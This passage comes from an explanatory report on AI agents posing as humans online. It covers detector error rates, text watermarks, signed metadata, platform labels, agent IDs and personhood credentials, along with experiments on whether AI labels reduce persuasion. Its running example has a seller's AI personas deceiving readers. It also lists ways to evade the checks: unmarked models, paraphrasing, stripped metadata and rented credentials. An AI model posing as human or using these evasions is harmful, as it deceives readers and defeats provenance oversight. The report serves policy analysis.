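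The study may also understate how well people can detect AI in other circumstances, since participants weren't warned during the chat that a teammate might be AI and couldn't look up an account's history or watch it for several weeks. But someone who gets one reply from the nurse about sleeping pills has less evidence than these participants had, and members of the Reddit forum apparently noticed nothing over four months. Asking people to watch for fakes is therefore weak protection. It could also do some harm, since more than a quarter of the judgments about real people in the experiment wrongly labeled them as AI.

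### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (1%) are undisclosed agents and 99,000 belong to people. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people will flag 950 agents and 4,950 people, so only 16% of its 5,900 flags will be correct.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags only 99 people, and about 91% of its flags are right. The general formula is:

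share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of accounts that are agents, c is the share of agents that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The table keeps c at 95%:

| Share of accounts that are agents | Flags that are right, 5% false-positive rate | Flags that are right, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
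| 10% | 68% | 99% |

Outsiders know least about the first column, as the dispute between Twitter and Musk showed. Published accuracy figures often hide this problem because many tests use equal numbers of human and AI examples, while the mix on most platforms is far from equal.

A detector with a lower false-positive rate will usually miss more agents, but the tradeoff can be worthwhile. If a stricter detector caught only half of 1,000 agents and wrongly flagged 99 people, 83% of its flags would still be correct.

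A 5% false-positive rate is too high for automatic bans. The platform in the example would remove more than five people for every agent. A ban also harms a wrongly flagged person more than it harms an agent's operator. The operator can open another account the same day, while the person may lose years of posts and contacts and then have to prove that they are human.

A flag is more useful as a reason to look further. If the platform ran a second check, with the same error rates, on the 5,900 flagged accounts, about 900 agents and 250 people would fail both checks, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. But this assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two text detectors might misjudge the same writers, so login or payment records would make a better second check.

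The average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Dawkins and colleagues warn that text detectors may have higher false-positive rates for people with different language skills. Suppose that 10% of the 99,000 humans write in a second language and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. It could wrongly flag just 3.3% of the other humans and still have an overall false-positive rate of 5%. Second-language writers would then make up 40% of the people wrongly flagged.

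Some of these writers also use AI to correct or translate their writing. A detector may correctly identify AI use in their posts but wrongly treat it as a sign of deception. A platform that banned such a writer for the way her text reads would silence a real person, while an AI agent posing as a nurse might pass the same test if its operator had trained the model on ordinary tweets.

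## Which signals of origin and identity survive on public platforms?

A detector has to infer whether software wrote a post. A provenance signal is information added deliberately, such as a hidden mark in the text or a label on the account, so reading one takes less guesswork. But a supplement seller who posts through software has a strong incentive to leave such signals out.

A mark on AI content identifies only the people who leave it in place, so a missing mark doesn't show whether AI made the content. By contrast, once most accounts have proof that they belong to a real or accountable person, readers start to distrust accounts without it, and honest people have to do the work of getting it.

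### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. A text watermark changes the draw, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes two ways to do this.

In the older design, from 2023, the software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and makes the green ones more likely. The division depends on a secret key and usually on the preceding words, so it keeps changing and readers don't notice it. Anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green tokens.

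Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and that marked text ends up 65% green. A 400-token story would contain about 260 green tokens, when chance would give 200. That excess is six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by luck. A 20-token comment would contain 13 green tokens instead of 10, and about 13% of unmarked comments would have at least that many. The general formula is:

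excess in standard deviations = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Here n is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. If the share of green tokens stays the same, the evidence grows with the square root of n.

The newer design leaves the probabilities unchanged but replaces the random numbers used to pick each word with numbers computed from the key and the last few words. These numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can check whether the text follows them. Claude's watermark works this way, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

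Both designs can mark text only where more than one word could plausibly come next. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and so can't carry a mark. There are hundreds of usable places in the nurse's account of her sleepless nights but very few in her one-line answer about grogginess.

OpenAI published figures for its own watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Mistral says its newer watermark does better, detecting 91–95% of passages at 256 tokens with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. Most comments are much shorter than these passages. The EU's Code of Practice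 doesn't ask companies to mark text of under 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University.

Editing makes AI-generated text much harder to detect. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to the Chinese news report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). This is probably because each changed word also spoils the check on the words after it. If the check on a word depends on the previous four, and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 24% of the words will still be intact and follow four intact words. An operator can automate the editing by having a second model paraphrase everything the first one writes.

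A mark that survives can also mislead. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a tradeoff between surviving edits and resisting forgery. If a watermark survives editing, somebody can change a harmless text into a malicious one and the mark will still attribute it to the AI company. Marks that nobody can forge, such as digital signatures, are easy to remove.

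Even an authentic watermark is little help in detecting deception. Anthropic's watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains no information about the user. A translation by Claude is fully marked, since Claude chose every word. If the volunteer who writes poorly in English had Claude translate her own opinion, her text would carry the same mark as the invented nurse's.

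Watermarks have one big advantage over detectors that judge style. Because the company controls both the marking and the detection, the detector's error rate is largely known in advance, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out. A person's unusual English shouldn't cause a false positive. A platform could therefore also safely combine many short posts from one account. In the green-token example, 100 comments of 20 tokens each would together be more than 13 standard deviations above chance. The platform would need access to the detector, though, and the operator would have to be using a marked model.

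### Which agents carry a watermark

By December 2026, Anthropic had added watermarks to the Claude models it lists as supported, including older ones, and applied them worldwide. On several older models, a customer who changes the randomness settings may get text without a reliable mark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

OpenAI watermarks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default only in the EU. For companies that connect their own software to its models, the watermark is off unless they turn it on. Publishing agents usually connect this way, so the supplement seller's vendor could leave its agent's text unmarked by keeping the default setting. In the EU, this would conflict with the vendor's legal duty to mark content, unless it marked the text another way.

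Downloadable (open-weight) models are a bigger gap. The software that runs a model adds the watermark while generating text, so people who run the model on their own computers can omit that step (InfoQ, 2026). The reported Iranian and Chinese campaigns used such models.

Claude's mark would probably catch some dishonest operators, because many of them are lazy. The fox8 operators left ChatGPT's refusals in their tweets, and people like them would probably leave a watermark in too. The Next Web (2026) is therefore a bit too harsh when it concludes that the mark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate", though the mark won't stop an operator who has read even a little about it.

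Checking for a mark is also difficult. Each company's detector recognizes only its own watermark, as Information Age notes, so an investigator would have to try several. Puccetti suggests solving this with a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. Access is also limited. Anthropic offers its text detector privately to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organizations case by case. Someone reading the nurse's story on her phone can't use either detector.

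### Signed metadata

Images, audio and video can carry a signed record of their origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies, publishes the main standard for these records. Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials.

A program that generates a picture writes a record of what it did, for example that it created the image with AI. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, then signs the record and the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes with a certificate naming the signer. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the fingerprint or the signature no longer matches.

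A valid credential proves that a particular signer made a particular statement about this exact file, but not that the statement is true. A genuine camera could sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated nurse, and the credential would correctly record that a camera took it.

The record is also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot removes it, and converting the file or uploading it to a platform can too. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that the system depends on users not trying to cheat, since anyone can delete the metadata before posting. Like China's hidden labels, the record can't be attached to a typed comment, because there is no file to carry it.

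AI companies therefore also add invisible watermarks to the pixels or sound. OpenAI says it has used Google's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA for images since May 2026, and added it to supported audio in July. These marks survive better than metadata, though compression, cropping and other edits can still degrade them.

### Whether platforms show the marks

A mark helps readers only if the platform looks for it and then displays a label. Several groups have tested whether platforms do this by posting AI-generated files and checking for labels.

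| Test | Uploads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 labeled (33%) |
| *The Washington Post*, 2025 | An AI video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
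| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 17 files, posted on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube where the format allowed | 36 of 59 uploads labeled (61%) |

In the first test, Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Only YouTube succeeded in the *Post*'s test, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few viewers would look, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

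The second Indicator audit found progress everywhere except on Instagram. According to the IPTC, a news-industry standards body, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's models. Indicator also found that labeling depended partly on the device used for the upload.

By September, Instagram had gone from worst to best at labeling AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that Instagram labeled 14 of 17 uploads, compared with 10 of 17 on TikTok, seven of 17 on X and five of eight on YouTube. The two tests used different AI tools and the second was small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But Instagram would have been unlikely to label 14 of 17 by chance if it were still missing six files out of seven.

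The researchers then downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools detect had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently attached its own AI label to the downloaded file. So when someone saves a labeled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere, the file they upload will often have no label or readable metadata.

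These tests only cover uploaders who leave the marks in place, because nobody tried to remove them. The same study looked at posts by ordinary users, searching for subjects such as war, floods and AI itself. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes that its experts identified, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some of the unlabeled videos may have come from tools that add no marks, but their viewers would have been equally uninformed.

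Viewers also have trouble checking content for themselves. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies that generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared not to have one, and only one of the available tools recognized all the images its own company had made.

None of these audits covered written posts. The four platforms in the September study describe their automatic labels in terms of images, video and sound, so they might label the nurse's AI-generated portrait but not her story or her 200 replies.

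### Labels for automated accounts

An account label avoids the problem of short posts because it applies to everything the account publishes. X introduced one in 2022. The owner links the automated account to a second account that manages it, and the profile then shows the word "Automated" and the manager's username. This is better than a plain "bot" label because readers can also see whom to ask about the account, although the manager's account can have an invented name too.

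On Bluesky, operators can add a "bot" label to their own profiles, and independent groups can run labeling services that users choose to follow. Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would label accounts that openly use automation. Instagram recently added a label that lets creators mark their whole account as AI, according to *Drowning in AI Slop*.

All of these labels work best for accounts with nothing to hide, such as bots that post earthquake alerts or paintings. The supplement seller could click the button on each of her 40 profiles, but her campaign depends on leaving them unlabeled. Relying on creators to label their own posts also works badly on TikTok. In August 2025 the non-profit AI Forensics studied accounts there that published AI content more or less automatically. Fewer than half of their posts disclosed the use of AI: creators had labeled 30% and mentioned AI in the captions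 of another 12%, and TikTok had labeled 1%.

### Location and paid verification

A platform can also publish what it observes about an account, without relying on the operator to disclose it. In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where it believes each account is based, along with the account's join date and number of username changes.

Within days, users found that many accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump appeared to be run from other continents. One of them, MAGA NATION, had more than 390,000 followers and appeared to be based in Eastern Europe, which few of its readers could have worked out from its posts.

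The feature was also sometimes inaccurate. X soon withdrew a related field showing where an account had been created, because the data were unreliable for older accounts. People who travel or use a virtual private network can appear to be in the wrong place, and X can warn readers only when it detects this. X also lets users show a broad region instead of a country, which matters to people whose governments punish what they write.

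Showing an account's location helps only against a persona that lies about where it lives. A nurse "from Ohio" who posts from Bangladesh looks suspicious, but the supplement seller may well live in Ohio herself. A foreign operator can also rent internet connections or phones in the right country. The location display probably worked so well in its first week because operators hadn't expected it.

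A verification badge should in principle be more informative, but on X it now mainly shows that somebody paid. When the platform was called Twitter, it gave its blue check to well-known accounts after checking who they were. Under Elon Musk, the badge became part of a paid subscription. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because the badge misled users about whether X had verified the people behind the accounts. The fine also covered violations concerning X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X has challenged the fine in court.

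The Commission objected to X's claim that it had verified users. The law doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them from falsely claiming to have done so. In the supplement seller's case, a misleading badge is worse than none, because a modest monthly fee can make the invented nurse look like someone whose identity X has confirmed. X could compare the payments for 40 subscriptions, but readers can't see them.

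### Credentials for agents

Researchers have proposed giving agents verifiable identities. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all planes of that type. An agent's ID would refer to one running instance. Someone dealing with the agent could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or past incidents. An investigator could use it to find whom to contact to have the agent shut down, which could have helped Scott Shambaugh.

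An ID can identify an agent without showing who sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, extends the protocols behind "Sign in with Google" buttons to link an agent to its user. It uses three signed digital certificates, called tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records the user's authorization of the agent, including what the agent may do and for how long. A platform that required all three could see that the nurse and the widower were both acting for the supplement seller, and could refuse to let her open 38 more accounts.

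The tokens prove permission, but not that a post is true or that the user wrote the instructions behind it. If an agency runs the accounts, the agency rather than its client could appear as the user. Most of these checks happen between computers, so the platform would also have to tell readers the results.

Companies have deployed only a modest part of this. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets a bot sign its web requests, much as Chan suggested for agents' browser actions. The bot's company publishes the public key on its website, so the receiving site can check the signature. This prevents a stranger from impersonating, say, OpenAI's agent, which was easy when bots identified themselves only by a line of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and large web-security companies such as Cloudflare check the signatures.

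A signature identifies the company whose software is visiting, but it doesn't have to identify the customer who sent it or the purpose of the visit. It also shares a weakness with watermarks, because an operator who wants an agent to pass as human can leave the signature out. Several commercial agents already present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Doublespeed goes further and posts from a farm of real smartphones, which look to a platform much like other users' phones.

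Signing could still become useful if sites gave signed agents permissions that unsigned ones couldn't get, such as buying tickets, because honest operators would then have a reason to sign. It is harder to think of a comparable reward for an agent posing as a nurse, which relies mainly on people thinking it is human. No major social network is known to require agent IDs or delegation tokens for posting.

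### Proving that a person is behind an account

If dishonest agents won't identify themselves, platforms could ask people to prove they are human. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a way to do this without revealing anyone's name. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The credential stays on the holder's device, which uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is.

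Each website receives a different pseudonym for the same person, so it can detect if someone tries to register twice but can't track them across other sites. The issuer can't find out where they used the credential. The design is meant to prevent this tracking even if the site and the issuer share their records.

Limiting each credential holder to one verified account per platform addresses the right problem with the supplement agent, that its 40 customers have one source. The seller has only one credential, so on a platform that enforced the limit, she would have to buy or rent the other 39 accounts from real people. At $30 per rental, the campaign would cost $1,170 more, which she might well pay. But any of those 39 people could report her, and an operator with 10,000 accounts would need to find almost 10,000 such people.

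The credential doesn't prove that a person wrote a post or that the post is true. The seller could connect her agent to her verified account, or lie about the pills herself. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues suggest letting people use their credentials to vouch for AI assistants, which would show that a real person vouches for the agent without revealing who.

A bigger problem is what happens to people who don't have one. Take the earlier example of a platform with 1,000 agents and 99,000 people, and suppose that no agent manages to get a credential:

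| Share of people with a credential | People without one | Share of accounts without one that are agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89,100 | 1% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 2% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 17% |

When few people have a credential, not having one is almost no evidence that an account is run by an AI agent. Even when 95% of people have one, five out of six accounts without it still belong to people. Blocking those accounts would shut out 4,950 of 99,000 people, the same number that a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag.

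The 4,950 would disproportionately include people without identity papers or a recent smartphone, refugees, and people who don't trust the issuer. The cryptography keeps sites from learning a user's name, but it can't stop an issuer from refusing a credential to someone it dislikes. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues discuss these risks and favor having several issuers. That gives people alternatives, but a person who qualifies with five issuers might get five accounts.

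Issuing credentials by biometrics has its own problems. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, photographs people's irises to check that they haven't signed up before, and has enrolled millions. In 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in Spain, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. An iris scan requires no identity papers, which helps some of the people whom a government scheme would exclude, but people can't replace their irises if the data leaks.

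By late 2026, no major social network required every user to have a personhood credential. Reddit said that, alongside its labels for automated accounts, it would ask only accounts that behave suspiciously to show that a person is behind them. Most users never have to prove anything under this approach, but Reddit first has to decide which accounts look suspicious, and it can miss a careful agent at that stage. EU governments are also due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These could make personhood credentials easier to issue, though their main purpose is to let people prove who they are.

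### What the nurse's readers would learn

The table shows what people could learn from each signal about the sleep-supplement accounts if it worked as intended, and how the seller could avoid the signal.

| Signal | Hidden fact it could reveal | How the seller avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | A machine helped write the post | Uses an unmarked model or paraphrases |
| C2PA metadata or image watermark | A machine made the nurse's portrait | Strips the metadata; uses a tool that adds no watermark |
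| X's "Automated" label | A machine runs the account, and which account manages it | Doesn't switch it on |
| Location display | None directly, though it can expose a false hometown | Posts from the right country |
| Paid badge | None | Buys one |
| Signed bot traffic | A machine is visiting the site (known to the platform only) | Doesn't sign |
| Agent ID with delegation tokens | A machine is acting, for whom, and that 40 accounts share one user | Poses as a human |
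| Personhood credential | None directly, but it limits how many accounts share one source | Rents other people's credentials |

No signal in the table directly shows that someone is paying to promote the pills. Delegation tokens come closest, because a reader who learns from them that the nurse acts for a supplement company can guess that the company is paying.

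## Does disclosure change what readers believe?

A reader can notice and understand a label and still be persuaded. Researchers test this by showing people the same material with different labels and comparing what they think afterwards. The results depend on what the label discloses and which reaction the researchers measure.

### Labels on AI-written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each person then read an AI-written argument about the policy and rated their support again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the argument, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

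The arguments moved people by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and a true difference of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. Among people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they weren't ignoring it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

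An invented nurse claims to be human, though, so the relevant comparison is between the AI label and the human label. Arguments labeled as AI-written moved people about one point less than those labeled as human-written, or 1.8 points less after the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second came close. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

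The experiment dates from 2024 and used topics on which few people have firm views. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more authoritative. Most importantly, the arguments were factual, and the researchers had corrected errors by hand. Gallegos and colleagues accept that labels could matter more if AI persuasion becomes more personal and human-like.

### Labels on conversations

Experiments in which people argue with a chatbot have given conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim that they believed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about five for the other claims. Whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as an "expert" made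 no significant difference.

However, "expert" implied a human without saying so. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI changed people's beliefs much less when they knew it was an AI. The 554 participants had negative views of the Covid vaccine, and those in the two debate groups argued with Claude Sonnet 4 about a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. One group knew they were talking to an AI. The other thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by about seven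 points among those who knew and 13 among those who didn't.

The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants considered the supposed human more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or that they had become warier of AI since the earlier study. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, so those who remained may have been unusually trusting.

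This experiment is the most like the sleep-supplement campaign because it combined a health topic with a false human identity. If the result holds up, the seller gains from hiding that the nurse is an AI, because a truthful label would make the campaign somewhat less persuasive.

### Disclosing the purpose

In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) compared an AI label with a disclosure of what the AI was trying to do. Each of 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. All of them knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot. The fullest disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

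| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| Prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. This is probably because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't cover posts in a social media feed. People reading a feed, including the nurse's readers, may have no idea that a machine is involved.

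Disclosing the campaign's purpose and instructions halved its effect. People also found its methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure caused these changes. The instruction to conceal the goal may have alarmed people most. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so it might lose less support.

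Information about the chatbot's political leanings can have a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A warning that the chatbot was biased against the person's party reduced persuasion by 28%, so most of the effect remained. People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they evidently had not just disengaged.

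### Belief, trust and sharing

Several experiments have found that AI labels change people's reactions. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Labeling a headline "false" had an effect three times as large. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

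In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,579 Americans in late 2023 about misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label barely changed people's stated willingness to share or like the post, while the "manipulated" label reduced it.

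These results are compatible with the ones above because belief in a claim, trust in a source and willingness to share are separate outcomes. Someone might doubt a picture but share it because it is funny, or distrust a chatbot but still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot but hardly reduced its influence, and a plain AI label changed neither.

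*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made people rate information as less accurate but had little effect on their support for the policies it promoted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author, though a low rating doesn't show that an argument failed to change readers' minds.

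The type of material probably matters too. Readers can assess the reasons in an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it. A headline offers little besides its claim, and a news photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded a real scene. The nurse's story is more like the photograph, so an AI label might have a larger effect on it than it had on the policy arguments.

### What sponsorship labels do

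Research on sponsorship labels goes back further. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers on blogs, television product placement and other paid content that doesn't look like advertising. It reports each effect as a correlation, where 0 means that disclosure made no difference and 1 or −1 is the strongest possible effect.

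| Outcome | Average correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Finding the message or its source credible | −0.13 |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 |
| Intending to buy the product or otherwise act | −0.02 (not significant) |

Sponsorship labels therefore do more to inform people than to protect them. A correlation of −0.11 means that disclosure accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much people like a brand. Most of that effect came from people understanding that someone was trying to persuade them. Recognizing the content as advertising improved people's memory of the brand without making them like it less. This fits the British chatbot experiment, where the purpose mattered but the category "AI" did not.

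Labels that mentioned the intent to persuade were more strongly correlated with understanding that intent (0.45) than other labels were (0.20), although the higher figure is based on only six results. Labels also helped adults recognize advertising much more than they helped children and teenagers.

People have to notice a label before it can change what they believe. The correlation between disclosure and recognizing advertising was 0.40 in samples where everyone was aware of the disclosure, and 0.21 in the other samples. *Blending in or standing out* tracked the eyes of 152 people looking at mock Instagram feeds. Logos, polished images and "shop now" buttons tended to catch their attention before the disclosure did. The nurse's posts would have none of these, so her readers would depend more on the label.

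Research commissioned by Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), found that 70% of the online population want to understand how influencers are rewarded (*Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing research report*). When asked to pick the three clearest of 16 labels, 37% of respondents included "Paid Partnership" and 27% included "AD" or "#ad". "#gifted" was among the weakest. Many people felt confident about spotting influencer advertising but did not always recognize it correctly (*Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing*).

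### Which hidden fact matters most?

No published experiment appears to have separately disclosed the use of a machine, the sponsor and the number of accounts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest by separating the use of a machine from its purpose, but everyone in their study knew a campaign was involved, and each person talked to only one chatbot. The sponsorship studies mostly concern real people or media companies. These studies suggest that readers react more to the purpose than to the use of a machine, but they provide no evidence about the number of accounts.

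The number of real customers behind a set of testimonials could greatly affect what a reader should believe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a supplement works, and that a customer is three times as likely to report recovery if it does. One real customer's story should raise her estimate to 43%, and stories from three independent customers should raise it to 87%. If the seller invented all three, her estimate should stay at 20%, because the seller would have posted them whether or not the supplement worked.

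Neither an "AI-generated" label nor the seller's name on one of the accounts would tell her which of these calculations applies.

Few people reason so precisely, but researchers could test whether their beliefs change in roughly the right direction. They could show people a discussion in which three accounts recommend the pills, and separately vary whether it discloses the AI, the seller and the accounts' common operator. Testing every combination would take eight groups.

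### Side effects of labels

If a platform labels only some AI content, people may trust the rest too much. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge claims in posts with images. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, people rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But where labels were in use, people also believed more false claims illustrated with real photographs and doubted more true claims illustrated with labeled AI images.

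Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47 for people who saw none. They seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a rough sign that a claim was false. One of the groups saw some incorrect labels, as users of a real platform would.

Warnings about misinformation cause a similar problem, which researchers call the implied truth effect. The research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after someone explains how the labeling works. The nurse's posts could therefore seem more credible if their operator leaves off the label while other operators use it.

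Honest people can also lose readers' trust. The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Most social media feeds now contain such a mixture. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people and organizations lost trust when they disclosed using AI, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026). Disclosure can lower trust in news outlets as well as in individual articles, as *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) points out.

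The volunteer who has AI translate her own opinion would probably face this penalty, and Altay and Gilardi's findings suggest that readers would assume AI had produced the opinion as well as the translation. The label "I wrote this and AI translated it" would be fairer to her than "AI-generated".

There is less evidence that people stop noticing labels. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues combined, sponsorship labels hurt brands less over the years but helped people recognize advertising just as well. People may have become used to sponsorship while still noticing the labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosing a chatbot's purpose could also become less effective with repetition. In their experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one, which suggests that many already expect such labels.

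### Is disclosure pointless if it doesn't reduce persuasion?

A critic of labeling laws could argue that legislators should drop them because AI labels leave content just as persuasive, make unlabeled falsehoods more believable and penalize honest users.

But making a message less persuasive is not always good. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the arguments used in their study. A reader convinced by a sound argument has no obvious reason to change her mind on learning that AI wrote it, so the label's lack of effect may reflect good judgment. A label that made people reject accurate information would do harm, and in the Covid experiment the AI label made a useful correction less effective.

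People may also have a claim to know who is trying to influence them, whether or not they end up agreeing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on philosophical work that holds that covert influence is wrong because it hides its purpose. Knowing the purpose can also affect other decisions, such as whether to support penalties for the campaign. These arguments support naming the principal and the goal more strongly than they support a plain AI label, which had no such effect in their experiment.

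Labels can be useful even to people who never read them. A platform could let users hide AI-generated posts, and researchers could count those posts to see how much of a debate comes from machines. Gallegos and colleagues mention informed choice and limiting the spread of AI material as purposes of labeling, but they didn't test either. Marks that only software can read would allow filtering and counting without the side effects of visible labels, but the counts would miss posts from any operator who removed the marks.

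The critic's argument is weakest for false personal testimony. The persuasion experiments mostly used facts and reasons, whereas the nurse's story should count for nothing once readers learn that she is invented. None of these experiments told people that a narrator was invented, and the Reddit experiment didn't test this either, because its readers learned the truth only after it ended. If experiments showed that such stories still sold pills after a clear disclosure, that would be a reason to ban invented customers outright, as consumer law already does, rather than let sellers label them.

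## How often are disclosure rules obeyed, and what raises compliance?

Nobody appears to have measured how often the operators of AI agents follow disclosure rules, but there is plenty of evidence on whether human influencers disclose that a company is paying them.

### Paid posts by human influencers

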